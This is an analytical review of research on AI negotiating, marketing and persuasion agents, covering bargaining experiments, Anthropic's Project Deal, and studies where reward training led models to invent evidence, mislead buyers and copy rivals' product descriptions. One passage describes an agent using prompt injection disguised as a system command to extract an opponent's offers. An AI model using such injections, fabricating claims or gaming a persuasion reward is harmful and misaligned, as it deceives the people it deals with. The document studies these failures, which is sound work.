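A negotiator can increase his own share while shrinking the deal. Suppose the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer values the item at either 100 or 60, with equal probability. The seller doesn't know which, and the buyer accepts any price up to his value. If the seller can make only one offer, a price of 60 always leads to a sale and earns him 20. A price of 100 leads to a sale half the time and earns him 30 on average. He does better by asking for 100, even though the average joint surplus falls from 40 to 30. Bergemann and colleagues cite Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 proof that when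 both sides' limits are private, no voluntary trading scheme that needs no outside subsidy can guarantee every worthwhile deal.

A seller who can make several offers may avoid the loss. He asks for 100 and comes down to 60 if the buyer refuses. If the buyer who values the item at 100 accepts the first offer, the seller makes every sale and earns 40 on average, which is the whole surplus. Compared with a single offer at 100, this creates 10 more in surplus. Compared with a single offer at 60, it creates nothing and moves 20 from buyers to the seller. The result depends on the impatience or ignorance of the buyer who values the item at 100, since he would do better to refuse the first offer and wait.

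The most successful model in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament bargained roughly this way. It opened far above cost, then conceded enough to close, and it had both the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. In the buyer's role, the model that conceded most readily had the lowest share and the fewest deals. So these five models showed no general trade-off between winning a large share and reaching agreement.

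The trade-off did appear when the same researchers trained smaller models, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Training the models to imitate generated examples of negotiation roughly doubled their share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then brought the deal rate back up but removed much of the extra share. Bergemann and colleagues trace the conflict to a reward that did not distinguish a sensible refusal from the acceptance of a losing deal. Some of the recovered deals may therefore have been bad, so a higher deal rate alone does not prove that joint surplus rose.

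In the MIT-led competition, Vaccaro and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.5 rate every set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness in pursuing one's own. Dominant agents claimed more of the value in price negotiations, but they also tended to talk for longer and to fail to agree, which offset part of that advantage.

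Across all the multi-issue negotiations, warm agents created more value than cold ones and earned more points for themselves because they reached more deals. Among the negotiations that ended in agreement, warmth had no significant effect on the value created, and warm agents earned slightly less than cold ones. Warmth therefore seems to have helped agents reach deals they would otherwise have missed, without leading them to better terms. Participants chose how warm to make their agents, so warm instructions may also have differed from cold ones in other ways that affected the results.

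Individual entries fit the general pattern. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release on the competition, an agent named "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents kept walking away from it, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport, listen, and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well at both creating and claiming value.

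A third agent, "Inject+Voss", claimed a lot of value by exploiting a weakness that human negotiators don't have. It used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to an AI model in text the model reads. It disguised its message as a system command, asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its final one, and promised that the answers would stay private. It then used the answers to press for better terms. Having them is almost the same as knowing the other side's reservation price. In a negotiation over one price, such information can help create value only by preventing a breakdown. Otherwise, it moves the price. The agents it negotiated with gave it ratings in the bottom 12 percent.

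By contrast, the entry that earned the most points in negotiations over several issues reasoned at length before negotiating. Its author told it to consider its own priorities, its limits and what the other side probably wanted, and to keep that reasoning hidden. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and left the second-best impression of any agent. Judged only by their own gains, both entries look excellent. The organisers could tell them apart because they had also recorded the value created and the other side's view.

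### How good are the terms that agents agree on?

Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether agents find the trade in their two-issue example. They ran 30 negotiations in each set-up with each of two small Llama models, which are open models from Meta. When the agents talked freely and reached a deal, they produced 75 percent of the largest possible joint surplus with one model and 76 percent with the other. Splitting both issues evenly would give 75 percent in the example.

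The averages do not prove that the agents split everything evenly, because the valuations varied between negotiations. In one conversation, the agents agreed that one of them would get 60 units of A and 40 of B. With the values in the example, that deal would give 320 if each agent got the larger part of the issue it wanted more, so they would have achieved a fifth of the available improvement. Requiring every offer to state the proposed share of each issue raised the figure for the larger model to about 83 percent but made little difference for the smaller one.

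Larger models did better in the supply-chain study, although the task was different. Liang and Xu found that agents reached agreement in 98.9 percent of negotiations and realised 95.4 percent of the largest possible surplus, before accounting for delay. The providers' most capable models averaged 98.9 percent of that maximum surplus, and their least capable averaged 91.0 percent. The difference is value created, because a quantity that matches demand better increases the two sides' combined surplus.

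But the agents were slow, taking 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium that Liang and Xu calculated, in which each side plays its best response and draws correct conclusions from the other's offers. Each extra round shrinks the surplus. If it shrinks by a tenth each time, a contract worth 100 in the first round is worth 81 in the third. At the rates in the experiment, delay destroyed between 21 and 34 percent of the largest possible surplus.

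Much of this loss might not occur in practice, because two programs can exchange three offers in less time than a human buyer takes to open an email. Liang and Xu treat the cost of delay as a stress test, not as an estimate of what firms lose. Delay would matter more if a person had to approve every offer or the goods were perishable.

Agents can also make serious errors while achieving a high joint surplus. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the most capable. Suppose the buyer in the earlier sale agrees to pay 110 for the item that is worth 100 to him. He loses 10 and the seller gains 70, so the joint surplus is still 60 and a score based on it would be perfect. To catch this mistake, a firm needs to check its own profit from each contract.

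### What decides the division?

Liang and Xu found large differences in how models from different companies divide the surplus, even when the same model played both sides. Buyers received an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. On a surplus of 60, the buyer would receive 18 more with Alibaba's models than with OpenAI's. Since the two agents in each game were equally capable, these differences came from the models' tendencies as buyers and sellers rather than from one agent's greater skill.

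Within one company's range, a more capable model won a larger share of the surplus. When a weaker OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. Capability was a poor predictor of a model's share when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's most capable model kept 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to other companies' best models, while Google's kept 48 percent as a seller and won 67 percent as a buyer. A procurement department could therefore improve its margins at its suppliers' expense by changing its AI provider, without any improvement in what it buys or how much.

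Liang and Xu told each agent how quickly its gains would shrink with delay. This setting influenced the division more than the company or the model did, accounting for 90 percent of the variation in the division that their design could explain. Bargaining theory predicts something similar, because the more patient side gets better terms. But a principal can instruct its agent to act more patient than the principal really is. The best setting varied with the model and with whether it was buying or selling.

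If both firms do this, the advantage may disappear, as with the stubborn agents Hadfield and Koh warn about. The firms may bargain for longer and still end up close to their original shares. In Liang and Xu's experiment, removing the cost of delay from the instructions entirely did lengthen the bargaining.

### Project Deal: prices and extra trades in a real market

In a negotiation between only two agents, neither can gain by taking a trade that someone else would have made. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) allows at least a rough look at this kind of gain, because it put many agents into one market with real belongings for sale. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave.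 The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system for a week without consulting the employees.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, everyone had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only the trades in one of the all-Opus markets were real, and the employees did not know which one until they had answered a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them. The trades in the mixed markets were not carried out, so the losses of people represented by Haiku were hypothetical.

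Anthropic compared prices for the same item across markets and estimated that an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Both differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer in two markets, for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. The extra $27 was purely a transfer from the buyer to the seller.

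Other price differences are harder to interpret. An Opus agent sold a laboratory-grown ruby for $65 after several agents bid up the price, whereas a Haiku agent asked for $40 and sold it for $35. If the bidding brought the ruby to someone who wanted it more, part of the extra $30 may reflect value created, as it did when the seller in the first example found a second buyer. Anthropic warns that the completed deals were not a random sample, and that its estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. Finding those opportunities would be a service, but its value would not show up separately in the price.

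Opus users also completed 2.07 more deals than Haiku users. Anthropic estimated this from the two mixed markets, controlling for everything that stayed the same about each person, such as the goods they had to sell. The extra deals are better evidence of value creation than the higher prices, since a voluntary trade normally leaves both sides better off. But each item could be sold only once, and every buyer had a limited budget. If an Opus agent bought a lamp that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought, the Opus user gained a deal, the Haiku user lost one, and the total number of deals stayed the same.

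If strong agents only took trades from weak ones, replacing the weak agents with strong ones would not increase the number of deals. The two mixed markets produced 364 deals and the two all-Opus markets produced 418. Since every deal involves two people, that is about 5.3 deals per person in the mixed markets and 6.1 in the all-Opus markets. If none of the Opus agents' extra deals had come at anyone else's expense, giving Opus to the half who had Haiku should have raised the average by about one deal per person. It rose by 0.8, which suggests that most of the extra deals were new.

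Four markets are too few to settle the question. The two all-Opus markets had the same participants and set-up, but one closed 186 deals and the other 232. That gap is larger than the average difference between the all-Opus and mixed markets, so chance could explain the whole result. An experiment with many more markets and varying proportions of strong agents could measure the effect.

Even a new deal may create little or no value. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The project's main results are counts and prices, which don't show what each object was worth to its new owner. Anthropic asked people beforehand what prices they would accept and pay, and those answers would allow a rough estimate of the joint surplus, with corrections for purchases like the second snowboard. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such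 a service, which is some evidence that the market as a whole was useful.

In Anthropic's Project Deal, telling an agent to be aggressive made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher, and once Anthropic allowed for that, no significant advantage remained. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. The agents could follow instructions; one, for example, talked like a cowboy down on his luck at its owner's request. Instructions had clearer effects in the MIT-led competition, where people had time to test and refine them, and in the supply-chain study, where they included figures for the cost of delay. Project Deal's participants gave their instructions in an interview of less than ten minutes, and one simply asked the agent to negotiate hard and start low when buying.

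The participants barely noticed which model had represented them. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. These averages could hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but participants' satisfaction with their deals did not differ significantly either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. All of them had seen the results of all four markets before they answered. A company that judged its negotiating agents by customer satisfaction could therefore miss a transfer of several dollars on a $12 purchase, even when customers could see the prices.

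## What does training for sales, votes or persuasion reward?

Training for sales, votes or persuasion rewards whatever changes the audience's choice, whether that is a useful fact or a made-up one. In a negotiation over price, the buyer usually knows what the item is worth to him. Marketing is harder to judge, because the agent's job is to change what the buyer believes the item is worth.

### Why a sale does not show what the advertisement did

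Suppose an advertisement leads someone to pay 50 for an item that costs the seller 40. Perhaps the item is worth 70 to the buyer, who had not known it existed. Perhaps it is worth only 30 to him, as in the earlier example of the misleading description. Or perhaps he was about to buy an identical item at the same price from a rival with the same costs.

| What the advertisement did | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Rival's gain | Total |
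|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told him about an item worth 70 to him | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Made him overrate an item worth 30 to him | 10 | −20 | 0 | −10 |
| Drew him away from a rival's identical item | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

A model trained on sales would earn the same reward in each case. The third case is business stealing, which is a small net loss because the advertisement costs money.

Economists have argued for a century about which case is typical. In *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, Bagwell (2003) sorts them into three camps. One, the persuasive view, holds that advertising changes people's tastes, makes them less sensitive to price and protects established firms from newcomers. Another, the informative view, holds that advertising strengthens competition by telling people about products and prices they would otherwise have to search for. Marshall had earlier distinguished "constructive"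 advertising, which informs, from "combative" advertising, which only moves buyers from one firm to another. After reviewing decades of measurements, Bagwell concluded that no single view is valid in all settings.

The third camp holds that an advertisement can make a product worth more to its owner, for example by giving it prestige. Suppose a man values a watch at 45 before he sees an advertisement and at 60 afterwards, and buys it for 50. He loses 5 by his earlier valuation and gains 10 by his later one. Braithwaite (1928) used the earlier valuation and showed that a monopolist's advertising can then benefit consumers only if the price falls. Economists in the third camp use the later one. So even if we knew that an advertisement only persuaded, we would not know whether it created value. *Informative Advertising in Concentrated, Differentiated Markets* also makes this point. False factual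 claims are easier to judge than changes of taste, because someone can check them against a product description or a list of evidence.

One market force favours honest sellers. Nelson argued in 1974 that reminding people of a product is most profitable when they liked it the first time, so sellers of good products gain most from advertising. The argument depends on customers buying again.

Firms already train language models to attract customers. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe one such model, AdLlama, in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. It suggests new wordings for Facebook ads. They collected past ads that differed only in their text, trained a second model to score wordings by how many clicks they would attract, and used those scores as the reward for training AdLlama. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers, AdLlama's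 users got 6.7 percent more clicks per view than advertisers whose model had only learned to imitate good examples (about 3.3 percent compared with about 3.1 percent).

Clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal, and purchases are a proxy for satisfied buyers. The reward penalized long texts and straying too far from the original model, but not false claims. An advertiser must approve each text before it runs, so someone who knows the product can reject an invented feature. Still, click counts can't show whether the extra clicks came from clearer wording or from exaggeration.

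### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines how such training changes the messages themselves, using simulated contests for sales, votes and social media engagement. Each contest starts from a real document: an Amazon description of an electronics product, the biography of a candidate for the US Congress, or a news article. A model turns it into a sales pitch, a campaign speech or a post, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then plays twenty people, based on short biographies that include one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and each person reads two competing messages and chooses one.

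El and Zou trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing message and trains the model to imitate the one most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback adds the task of predicting what each audience member thought of the two messages. Each trained model then competed against its original version on 1,024 new documents.

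A larger model, GPT-4o, judged the messages. For sales, it decided whether a pitch would probably count as an unfair or deceptive practice, using wording from American consumer law. One trained model, for instance, advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the description did not mention the material. For "disinformation", GPT-4o checked only whether a message contained a number that was not in the source. This included a post that gave 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. A false statement without a number would not count. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 sampled messages for each test.

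El and Zou report in their 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning summary that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent increase in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3 percent increase in sales means that the trained model won 56.3 percent of the choices. The sales and vote pairs each combine results from different training runs, so the table puts each gain beside the change in the same run.

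| Contest | Model and training | Gain in share of choices, in points | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Votes | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Votes | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
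| Engagement | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Engagement | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The evidence on sales is weak. An increase from 2.28 to 2.60 percent is about three more flagged pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the judge three times, and its figure for the untrained model alone varied between 1.76 and 2.54 percent. The evidence is stronger for Qwen's social media posts, where the number flagged rose from about 17 to 49, far more than the variation between runs. But Llama gained engagement while inventing fewer numbers.

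Across all the tests, including two further ones for populist language and encouragement of unsafe acts, the flagged share rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Deceptive marketing and populist language again rose on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Competition for an audience seems to increase some kinds of misconduct in these models, but not reliably all kinds.

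El and Zou did not measure whether the audience ended up worse off, and the simulated buyers in the sales contest could hardly have ended up worse off. Each buyer has to choose between two pitches for the same product, so he gets the same item either way and total sales cannot rise. If the prices are equal, everything the trained seller gains comes from the other seller, which makes the contest a case of Marshall's combative advertising. In a real shop, a false claim could do more damage by selling people things they do not want. But real shoppers, unlike the simulated buyers, can also look things up, leave bad reviews and go elsewhere next time.

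The persuasive skill carried over to real people. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. Nobody received a product, so the test could not measure whether buyers would have been disappointed.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, and fact-checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gain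 to the models' ability to find and deploy information quickly. That would help explain the loss of accuracy if listeners hearing many facts at once have little chance to check them.

### A courtroom with a fixed list of evidence

In most debates it is hard to tell which claims a speaker has made up. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a game based on trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each of the 1,221 cases has a fixed list of evidence. One language model plays the prosecutor and sees the list, while another plays a juror, who learns only what the prosecutor reveals in three messages and states the probability of guilt after each one.

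The prosecutor's reward, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, is

reward = juror's final belief − juror's initial belief

A "stubborn" juror starts at 0.10 and a neutral one at 0.50. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the defendant did it.

Wei and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, for 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Against stubborn jurors, the smaller model's average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and the larger one's from 0.37 to 0.86. These jurors started out 10 percent sure of guilt, so the largest possible shift was 0.90, and after training the average juror finished 96 percent sure. The evidence was much stronger in some cases than in others, so a juror who ends up almost certain in nearly all of them has learned very little about whether any particular defendant is guilty.

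Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the prosecutor's first message, which relied mostly on real evidence, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and noted that there was no eyewitness and no confession. In the next message, the prosecutor invented a handwritten confession and surveillance video from the pub where the men had met.

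The juror was unusually easy to deceive, because its instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true" and there was no defence lawyer to object. These conditions reward inventing evidence about as much as possible, so the numbers are a poor guide to how often a model trained to sell would lie to a sceptical customer. They are more relevant to a buyer who reads about an unfamiliar product and cannot check the description. The trained models also invented more in two games they had never practised, one about persuading a buyer to view a house and the other about giving nutrition advice.

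To test whether the reward favoured dishonesty in particular, Wei and colleagues sorted the prosecutors' methods into 42 strategies. They called 31 aligned (acceptable) and 11 misaligned, because these distort facts or coerce the listener. They then examined which strategies went with a higher final belief across 8,800 games, allowing for differences between cases, models and instructions. Misrepresenting real evidence, inventing evidence and telling the juror what probability to adopt were among the most successful, but logical argument also went with higher belief. The reward favoured both kinds of strategy, so training could strengthen whichever the model happened to find first.

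These are correlations, and a strategy may appear in successful games without causing the success. The strategies classed as "aligned" also include time pressure, claims of scarcity and appeals to what the listener already believes, all of which can lead people to buy things they later regret. A prosecutor could also leave out everything that favoured the defence without using a misaligned strategy. Wei and colleagues therefore measured how the prosecutor persuaded, which is only part of what we would need to know to judge whether the juror was better off for listening.

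### Lying, or failing to notice?

A model may make a claim that it can identify as false, or it may fail to detect that the claim has no support. Both mislead the juror, but they could need different remedies. Wei and colleagues tested which was happening by showing models their own fabrications and asking whether each was a true fact about the case.

Wei and colleagues used two methods to ask the model whether a fabricated claim was true. In the first, the model saw the case and the evidence but was not playing the prosecutor. In the second, they replayed the conversation up to just before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt and demand a truthful answer. If the model calls the claim false, it was able to recognise the fabrication, which points to deception. If it calls the claim true, it probably failed to notice the fabrication, which they call hallucination. They collected 100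 fabrications from each model at the start, middle and end of training, and tested all three versions of the model on each set.

Both were happening. Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise, which suggests that the models had become more brazen, but later versions of a model were also worse than earlier ones at recognising the same fabrications. Models also accepted more false claims when they were playing the prosecutor than when they were not. A model in the middle of a prosecution might lose track of the evidence, or it might keep lying when the judge asks, and the test can't fully separate these two explanations.

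### What reduced the misconduct, and what it cost

The simplest remedy Wei and colleagues tried was to list all 42 strategies in the model's instructions and forbid the 11 misaligned ones. In models that had not yet been trained to persuade, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2 percent for the smaller model and 13.8 percent for the larger.

They then added clean demonstrations, example games without any misaligned strategy, for the models to imitate. With examples that each model had produced itself, the reductions were 19.2 and 27.2 percent. With examples from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 45.1 percent for the smaller model but only 16.4 percent for the larger.

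The models soon went back to the forbidden strategies once Wei and colleagues trained them on belief shift alone, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat better behaved. Some models listed the prohibitions correctly in their written reasoning and then broke them.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy that a judging model found in a game, so using one increased the reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. The table compares the results with those from training on belief shift alone. Each change is relative to the model before reinforcement learning.

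| Training | Misaligned strategies, smaller model | Misaligned strategies, larger model | Belief shift, smaller model | Belief shift, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shift alone | more than +25% | more than +25% | +76% | +132% |
| Guidance and penalty | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations and penalty | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

With the penalty, the models still became more persuasive, but by much less. Adding the demonstrations improved both measures, probably because they gave the model some honest methods that worked from the start. The full combination struck about the same balance between persuasion and misconduct as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 in the same game.

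The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, perhaps partly because it counted each kind of strategy only once per game. A prosecutor that had already invented one document received no further penalty for inventing five more. Another weakness is that the same model judged misconduct for both the penalty and the final results, so a prosecutor could have improved its score by learning what the judge overlooked. This is less likely to explain the whole improvement, because human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of the judge's verdicts in a sample of 30 games, and about half the model versions in those games had trained with the penalty.

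Extra training made the models almost perfect at recognising fabrications, but they still used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before. Models trained with the penalty behaved better without becoming noticeably better at spotting false claims. In this game, the models' conduct depended more on which behaviour was rewarded than on how well they could recognise fabrications.

Losing persuasive power puts the prosecutor at a disadvantage, but much of that loss may not harm anyone else. A prosecutor with a weak case ought to leave the juror in doubt, and a seller whose product does not suit a customer ought to lose the sale. Some of the loss could still be harmful if the penalty also made models argue strong cases too weakly. To separate the harmful loss from the rest, Wei and colleagues would have had to record whether each juror's belief moved towards the right verdict, as well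 as how far it moved.

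## Who loses when AI sellers rewrite their own product descriptions?

Rival sellers lose sales when AI sellers rewrite their own product descriptions, and buyers also lose if they can no longer use the descriptions to tell good products from bad. Measuring the buyers' loss requires a market in which the products differ and someone has checked what each can do. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built such a market from real software tools, with AI agents as both buyers and sellers. The title refers to the growth of claims in product descriptions, by analogy with monetary inflation.

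### A market with a record of the truth

The tools collect public data from Amazon or Instagram. For each platform, Tang and colleagues took ten popular tools from Apify, an online store for such tools. Each question was about one fact about one product or account, such as a product's bestseller rank. Thirty products and twelve kinds of fact, or fields, gave 360 questions about Amazon, and there were another 360 about Instagram. Before the market opened, the researchers ran every tool on every product and account and graded the output by fixed rules, so they knew which tools could answer which questions.

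On Amazon, the best tool answered 92 percent of the questions, the second best answered 83 percent, and four answered none, including a database of sellers' contact details. A buyer who chose at random would get an answer 28 percent of the time, while one who always chose the right tool for each question would get an answer 98 percent of the time.

Each tool had a seller agent, which saw the vendor's original description, a specification of the inputs the tool accepts, one real output, all the current descriptions, and how many times buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. The agent's only stated objective was to get its tool selected more often in the next round, and it had no instructions about honesty or exaggeration. It could rewrite the tool's description, in up to 300 characters, before each of nineteen rounds. All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model, and the researchers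 tested five models.

The buyers were two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. For each question, the buyer read the ten descriptions in random order and had to choose one tool. It knew all the tools cost the same, but saw no vendor names, ratings or sales figures, so sellers could compete only through their wording. Real shops give buyers more information, so the same wording would probably do less damage there.

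An AI judge listed the fields that each description claimed, and Tang and colleagues compared them with the sample output that the seller saw and with what the tool returns across products or accounts. A claim is unsupported if the field is missing from the sample. This measures honesty, because the seller could have checked the sample. A field is overclaimed if the tool returns it for fewer than half of the products or accounts. This measures accuracy. A seller whose sample happened to include a rare field could make an honest but inaccurate claim. For buyers, the main measure is task success, the share of questions that the chosen tool could answer.

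### Two outcomes

Sellers on all five models claimed more fields than the vendors had claimed. Those on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stayed close to their evidence, but about half of the claims from sellers on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had no support in the sample output. The table gives averages for Amazon over the last five rounds, with the lowest and highest values among the first four models.

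| Measure | Vendors' original descriptions | Four milder models | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims per description | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 4.5 |
| Overclaimed fields per description | 0.4 | 0.9 to 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Choices that went to the most capable tool | 63% | 21% to 70% | 11% |
| Task success | 87% to 89% | 88% to 92% | 30% |

Every round had 360 choices at equal prices, so rewriting could shift sales between sellers but not raise their total earnings. The overall effect on welfare therefore depends almost entirely on whether buyers got their answers.

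When the four milder models rewrote the descriptions, buyers mostly still completed their tasks, so the rewriting mainly shifted sales from some sellers to others. With DeepSeek's model, for example, the best Amazon tool's share of the choices fell from 63 to 21 percent, but task success hardly changed because buyers chose other tools that could supply the same fact.

Some of the redistribution came with better information. When Claude Code bought from Grok sellers on Amazon, the best tool's share fell to 53 percent while task success rose from 87 to 94 percent. Using the best tool for everything would have given 92 percent, so buyers must have sent some questions to other tools that could answer what the best one could not. The best tool's vendor lost business, but the additional answers created value. On Instagram, success rose from 74 to 93 percent with the same pairing. Success ended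 higher than it began in eleven of the sixteen markets with milder models.

When Codex bought on Amazon from sellers running GPT-5.6 Sol, the best tool's share fell to 8 percent and the success rate fell from 89 to 83 percent. Claude Code chose the best tool 90 percent of the time when buying from sellers running the same model. A vendor's income can depend heavily on which AI system its customers use.

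With Gemini sellers, buyers lost most of what the market had offered them. They ignored the database of seller contacts, for example, as long as its agent described it correctly. In the fourth round the agent began to present it as a product scraper, and by the sixth the agent was using the opening sentence and field list of the real product scrapers. Buyers then chose the database up to 53 times in a round, although it could not answer any questions. The agent twice went back to an accurate description, and each time buyers stopped choosing the database until the agent copied the scrapers again.

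Once most sellers had copied the same few descriptions, the wording no longer helped buyers choose. For 61 to 79 percent of the questions, buyers took whichever tool came first in the list, and because the order was random, these choices were effectively random too. On Amazon, task success fell from 89 to about 30 percent, close to the 28 percent that random choice would achieve. On Instagram, it fell from 77 to 40 percent.

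Suppose each call costs the buyer 1, an answer is worth 3 to him, and running the tool costs its vendor nothing. Over 100 questions, the two situations on Amazon compare as follows.

| Questions answered | Vendors' gain | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 100 | 167 | 267 |
| 30 | 100 | −10 | 90 |

The vendors' combined earnings did not change, so the missing 177 is deadweight loss. Tools that could answer almost nothing took between a quarter and two fifths of the choices, so their vendors gained at most about 40 by helping to destroy more than four times as much. Unlike in Tullock's contests, the waste came from the loss of useful descriptions and not from the sellers' spending, which was only about one cent per turn for a Gemini seller.

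### Why free claims can become worthless

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener cannot check. Such statements can still inform the listener if the two sides want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information a better-informed speaker can convey when their interests differ somewhat from the listener's.

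Wolitzky's MIT course notes, *Lecture 4* (2024), give a version that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer wants to order an amount equal to the quality, the seller always wants an order larger by b, and both dislike large misses much more than small ones. If b is 0.1 and the buyer believed the seller's exact quality figures, the seller would add 0.1 to each one, so exact figures cannot be credible.

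Vaguer words can be. Let the seller say "low" when quality is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The buyer then orders the average of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A seller with a quality of exactly 0.3 wants an order of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no seller gains by using the wrong word. In general the dividing line lies at

1/2 − 2b

As b grows, the line moves down until "high" covers almost everything. Once b reaches 0.25, there is no line left, and the buyer learns nothing from the seller's words.

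A seller that wants to be chosen regardless of what its tool can do is in an even worse position. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a job applicant who wants the better-paid post whatever her ability. She will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. But there are exceptions, such as Wolitzky's example of a seller with two goods and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller can credibly say which good is better, because he wants a sale and does not mind which one he sells. That raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds, and both sides gain.

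The theory explains why a seller would exaggerate but doesn't predict whether it will. Sellers on four of the five models mostly held back, even though they had the same incentive as those on Gemini. Farrell and Rabin remark that people also lie less than game theory suggests they should. Nothing in the market enforced this restraint, so a vendor with a weak tool could switch to a model that exaggerates more.

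*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) models how trade can fail when buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, or "lemons". In the model, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality, so every sale would create value, 0.5 per car on average. But buyers cannot see quality, so all cars must sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. At any price p, the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2 and are worth only 3p/4 to buyers, so no cars are sold.

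Nobody is cheated in that market because nobody buys, but all of the potential surplus is lost. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the amount by which buyers are cheated and the honest trade it drives out.

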